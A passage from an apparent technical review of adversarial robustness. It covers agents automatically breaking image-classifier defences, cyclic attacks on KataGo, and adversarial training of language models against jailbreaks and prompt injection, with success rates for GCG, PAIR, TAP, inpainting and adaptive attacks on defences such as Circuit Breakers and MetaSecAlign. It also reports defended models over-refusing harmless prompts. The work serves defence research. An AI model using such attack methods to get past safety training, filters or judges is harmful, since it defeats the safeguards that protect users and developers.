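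The agent works through four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 implementations into a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single-step attack then worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Most failures were early software engineering problems. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that it didn't have. But some failures were in the central task of adapting the attack to the defence. When a defence's gradients pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right fix, and finding it is what made the attacks of 2018 and 2020 adaptive.

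The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real implementations. A combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the tidy versions. These models date from 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since, so current agents can break at least 37% of the real implementations.

But that figure isn't the share of defences with false claims. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, just over half, so it would count as unbroken. Another adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's study scores 86.11% and 41.47%, just under half, so it would count as broken, even though its published accuracy under attack was less than five points too high. Some of the 51 defences already had published breaks, although Carlini and colleagues found that showing the agent the earlier attack paper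 barely helped.

Agents can also invent better attacks, at least against language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with a library of existing attacks, their past results and a program that scored each new method using a fixed amount of computation. They proposed methods, tested them and built on the results without human help. The methods they found outperformed more than 30 existing ones, including versions with automatically tuned settings. Although the agents developed these methods on small, unrelated models with random target outputs, they still worked against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model built to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes.

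The agent's cost matters as much as its success rate. A run of the 2025 agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, whereas an adaptive attack by experts takes far more time than most reviewers have. If agents learn to handle misleading gradients reliably, journals and conferences could have every new defence attacked before publishing it. However, developers could use the same agents while designing their defences, which would make the agents a fixed test too.

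### Which defences get re-tested

Tramèr and colleagues wanted each of the 13 defences in their 2020 study to illustrate a different idea, and they dropped any defence they expected to fail in the same way as another. If they had chosen the 13 at random, the failure of all of them would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of comparable defences would fail too. *AutoAdvExBench* similarly includes only a few versions of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the rest. Both studies therefore describe the variety of ideas for defences better than they describe the average published paper.

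Publication bias probably makes the record of published defences look worse than it is. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. A researcher who tries to break a defence and fails has even less to publish. Carlini worked on the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, and Tramèr on the last two, so the choice of targets may also reflect the kinds of weakness they know how to exploit.

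Missing or broken code could have the opposite effect, making published defences as a group look more robust than they are. Croce and Hein couldn't test several defences because the developers didn't reply or had no model to share, and four in five of the papers selected for *AutoAdvExBench* were dropped because their code wouldn't run. Developers who publish working code make their claims easy to check and may well have checked them more carefully themselves, so the untested defences could be worse than the tested ones.

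The 2018 study suffers least from these problems because it covered nearly a whole conference, and seven of the nine defences it examined failed. Selection also doesn't easily explain why plain adversarial training has held up better than the rest. The difference appears within single studies, where the same people attacked both, and more people have attacked adversarial training than any other defence. Seven years of attacks have lowered Mądry and colleagues' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only a few percentage points, while a typical rival lost most of its claimed robustness in its first independent evaluation.

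## Adversarial training of game-playing and language models

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences on images, but image classification is an unusually well-defined problem. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, and anyone can check whether the label changed. Attackers have no such limit in Go, where an opponent may play any legal move, or in a conversation with a language model, where a user may send any text. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, point out that this changes the goal of training. An image classifier should give the same answer when an image is changed slightly, whereas a language model should never give certain answers, whatever the input.

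### Go programs against newly trained opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents an opponent that beats KataGo by steering the game towards a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudges and then loses. The opponent is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. One of the paper's authors learned this cyclic attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

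Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the weakness. Go has no ε to set, so they measured robustness in three other ways: whether the program avoids game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make, how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and whether it can overcome a weakness by searching longer before each move. The attacker can query the program's network but can't compute gradients through it, so the opponent learns by playing against a frozen copy.

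Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first, which was to start at most a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the new KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the convolutional networks in earlier programs caused the vulnerability.

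The table shows how often new opponents beat each defended program. Visits measure how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 for superhuman play. For comparison, the original opponent won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

| Defended program | New opponent | Visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | new, non-cyclic strategy | 512 | 91% |
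| Attack positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained, cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In each round, KataGo soon learned to win more than 95% of games, at 256 visits, against the opponent it was training on. But a separate opponent, which had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the final program, still won 81% of games against that program at 512 visits. It used another form of the cyclic attack. KataGo had learned to defend against particular forms of the attack rather than the general idea, although people find the different forms about equally easy to defend against.

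Weak attackers also made some versions look better than they were. The opponents in rounds five, six and eight won relatively few games, but the ninth-round opponent beat every version of the program. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier opponents had got stuck in local optima, as a single PGD run can.

The training did make attacks harder. With more search, the nine-round program almost stopped losing to the separately trained opponent, but it kept losing to the last opponent in its own series. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

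### Why searching over text is hard

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the model processes for someone else.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. An image attack has even more possibilities to search, but it can follow the gradient. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient describes the effect of changing an embedding slightly. An attacker editing text has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient may be badly wrong about the effect of such a large change. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes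 that tokenization is not differentiable.

The best-known gradient attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients only to suggest changes and runs the model to test them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to optimise 20 tokens, and even with this many queries, gradient attacks on text remain unreliable.

A low success rate may therefore mean that the attack was weak. To check for this, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) adapts an earlier test that runs an attack on cases where an adversarial example is known to exist. For text, the researchers find such cases by brute force and then run the attack on the same search space. They used this test after existing text attacks had limited success against chat models. GCG appeared a month after the paper, and in Mazeika and colleagues' tests it succeeded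 on 65.5% of requests to Vicuna 7B, an open chat model.

### Training against optimised text

Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model against GCG with a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). One GCG attack took about 20 minutes, far too long to start afresh at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each step, they drew eight prompts from the pool and improved them a little against the current model. They then trained the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. The training data also included ordinary conversations to help keep the model useful.

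They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which starts from the same base model but had no training to avoid harmful answers. These are the attacks' success rates:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt (similar to GCG) | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN (evolves such jailbreaks) | 75.0% | 17.0% |
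| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 lowered every success rate, but it helped least against the attacks least like GCG. On the 200 requests that involved neither copyright nor extra context, TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time but GCG never did, so testing only with GCG would have made the model look almost perfectly robust.

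*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) repeats the experiment on three small models with a different training attack. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, and the training attack stopped working entirely. But PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time, and an attack spread over several turns of conversation worked nearly as well as before.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2-trained model also often refused harmless requests when their grammar resembled that of the harmful training requests. Rephrasing a request, whether harmless or harmful, could reverse the model's decision. The model had apparently learned to use the style of the training data as a shortcut, much as FGSM-trained networks learn to recognise FGSM's pattern. Common benchmarks missed the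 problem because they test models without the chat format used for real users' messages.

### Training on embeddings and activations

Gradient search works well again if the attacker can change the embeddings directly. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten gradient steps inside a small ball around each token's embedding. The ball's radius is at most a tenth of the average embedding's length, so replacing one token with another would probably move the embedding outside the ball, and most points inside it don't correspond to any text. This training is therefore not guaranteed to help against real prompts.

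The PAIR attack succeeded on 10% of requests to a Zephyr model trained with CAT, compared with 40% for one trained with R2D2, and CAT took about 1/299 as much computation. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all failed on every request to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, after it was trained with a variant called CAPO. In a test on another model, the same training without perturbations brought no improvement.

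Some of the evidence comes from small samples. The tests used 40 requests, and no failures in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points. PAIR also still often succeeded against two of the models trained with CAT.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied PGD to the embeddings and four layers of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG, from 8.9% to 3.3% for PAIR, and from 48.8% to 6.8% for an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer for it. Training had used none of these attacks, so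 the robustness carried over to them.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found an attack to which it did not carry over. Their inpainting attack uses a separate language model to generate prompts that would naturally lead to a given answer. They compared several defences on Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests. The last column counts a request as broken if any attack in their set succeeded:

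| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT (GCG and embeddings) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and embeddings (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

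Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to two separate errors. Training may miss the worst point near a training prompt, or an attacker may send a prompt that is far from every training prompt. CAT and LAT mainly address the first error, so an ordinary rephrasing or translation can still fall outside the ball they cover around each training prompt.

CAT stopped random variations but not inpainting, and training on generated prompts alone did the reverse, much as ℓ∞ training and rotation training each failed to protect image classifiers against the other attack. Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, combines CAT with generated prompts and does far better overall. However, its training prompts came from the same method as the inpainting attack, so the 32% success rate is for a kind of attack the model had trained on, though with new requests. Both DAT and CAT lowered the model's score from 66%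 to 46% on a test of whether it answers harmless requests that look dangerous.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the training examples that are hardest for the model. This may make better use of existing data, but it can't add kinds of prompt that the data lack.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. *CHASE* (2026) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, without giving it any known jailbreak templates, and then trains the defended model on the attacks it finds. The defended model also became more robust to other attacks, but it refused more than 70% of harmless prompts in categories such as figurative language and fiction. *CHASE* claims that earlier work tested R2D2 and CAT only on the attacks they were trained on, but the results above show otherwise.

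Robustness carried over better in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take both pictures and text. Adversarial training of the whole model added 2.6, 3.2 and 5.2 percentage points on a question-answering test at ε = 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, under a stronger combination of attacks than the one used in training. But the attacks changed only the picture, within an ordinary ℓ∞ ball, so this result is closer to the image case than to open-ended text.

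### Adaptive attacks and layered defences

None of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' table was designed for a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose adaptive attacks broke most of 12 defences more than 90% of the time, includes three that train the model on examples of attacks:

| Defence | Protects against | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | jailbreaks | 100% |
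| StruQ | prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | prompt injection | 96% |

MetaSecAlign's original evaluation found a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. In Hu and colleagues' tests of Circuit Breakers, which redirects the internal activations linked to harmful answers, GCG succeeded 3% of the time and PAIR 9%. An adaptive attack broke Circuit Breakers by using a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write better attacks.

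The researchers compare these failures to those of image networks trained on weak or precomputed perturbations. They expect meaningful robustness only from training that optimises attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. R2D2, CAT and LAT train this way, but the researchers did not test them. They did break Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained with a min-max objective.

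More than 500 people also took part in a contest to break the defences. On a subset of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. Image attacks don't need human attackers, since a person can't find a useful pattern of tiny pixel changes by hand. For text, an evaluation that uses only automated attacks can still overstate robustness.

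Deployed language models often have several layers of protection, such as filters on the request and the answer. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that both miss, so this calculation doesn't apply. The adaptive attacks still succeeded against several filters combined, though the researchers think filters are worth having against less determined attackers.

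Layers of defense also make it harder to tell which part of a system is robust. Mazeika and colleagues could not measure the robustness of Anthropic's Claude models separately from the service's filters, which they couldn't switch off. They left separate filters out of their main comparison because each one needs an attack designed for it.

### No exact solver and no exact score

Exact solvers reveal missed failures in small image networks, but there is no equivalent for the models in this section. These solvers already struggle with tiny transformers, and the language models above have billions of parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats Carlini's point that it is unclear how anyone would check that a model's robustness to text attacks had been solved.

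A solver would also need an exact definition of failure. Go has one, because its rules determine who won. For language models, researchers usually ask another model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set, while earlier judges agreed on 64% to 88%. Even the best judge's errors matter when few attacks succeed. If an attack truly succeeds on 2% of requests and the judge is wrong about 7% of harmful and harmless answers alike, the measured success rate is almost 9%.

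Because the judge can make mistakes, the result of an attack also no longer gives the strict upper limit on robustness that it gives for images. The measured success rate of a jailbreak can be too high as well as too low. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge had counted were false. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a manual check of all its successful attacks, partly because attacks can also fool the judge.

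*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human labels across attacks and models. A judge that did well in its original validation could become unreliable when the attack or the model changed, and how unreliable it became depended on the combination of the two. Two defences can therefore get different scores under the same attack and the same judge only because the judge misclassifies one model's answers more often.
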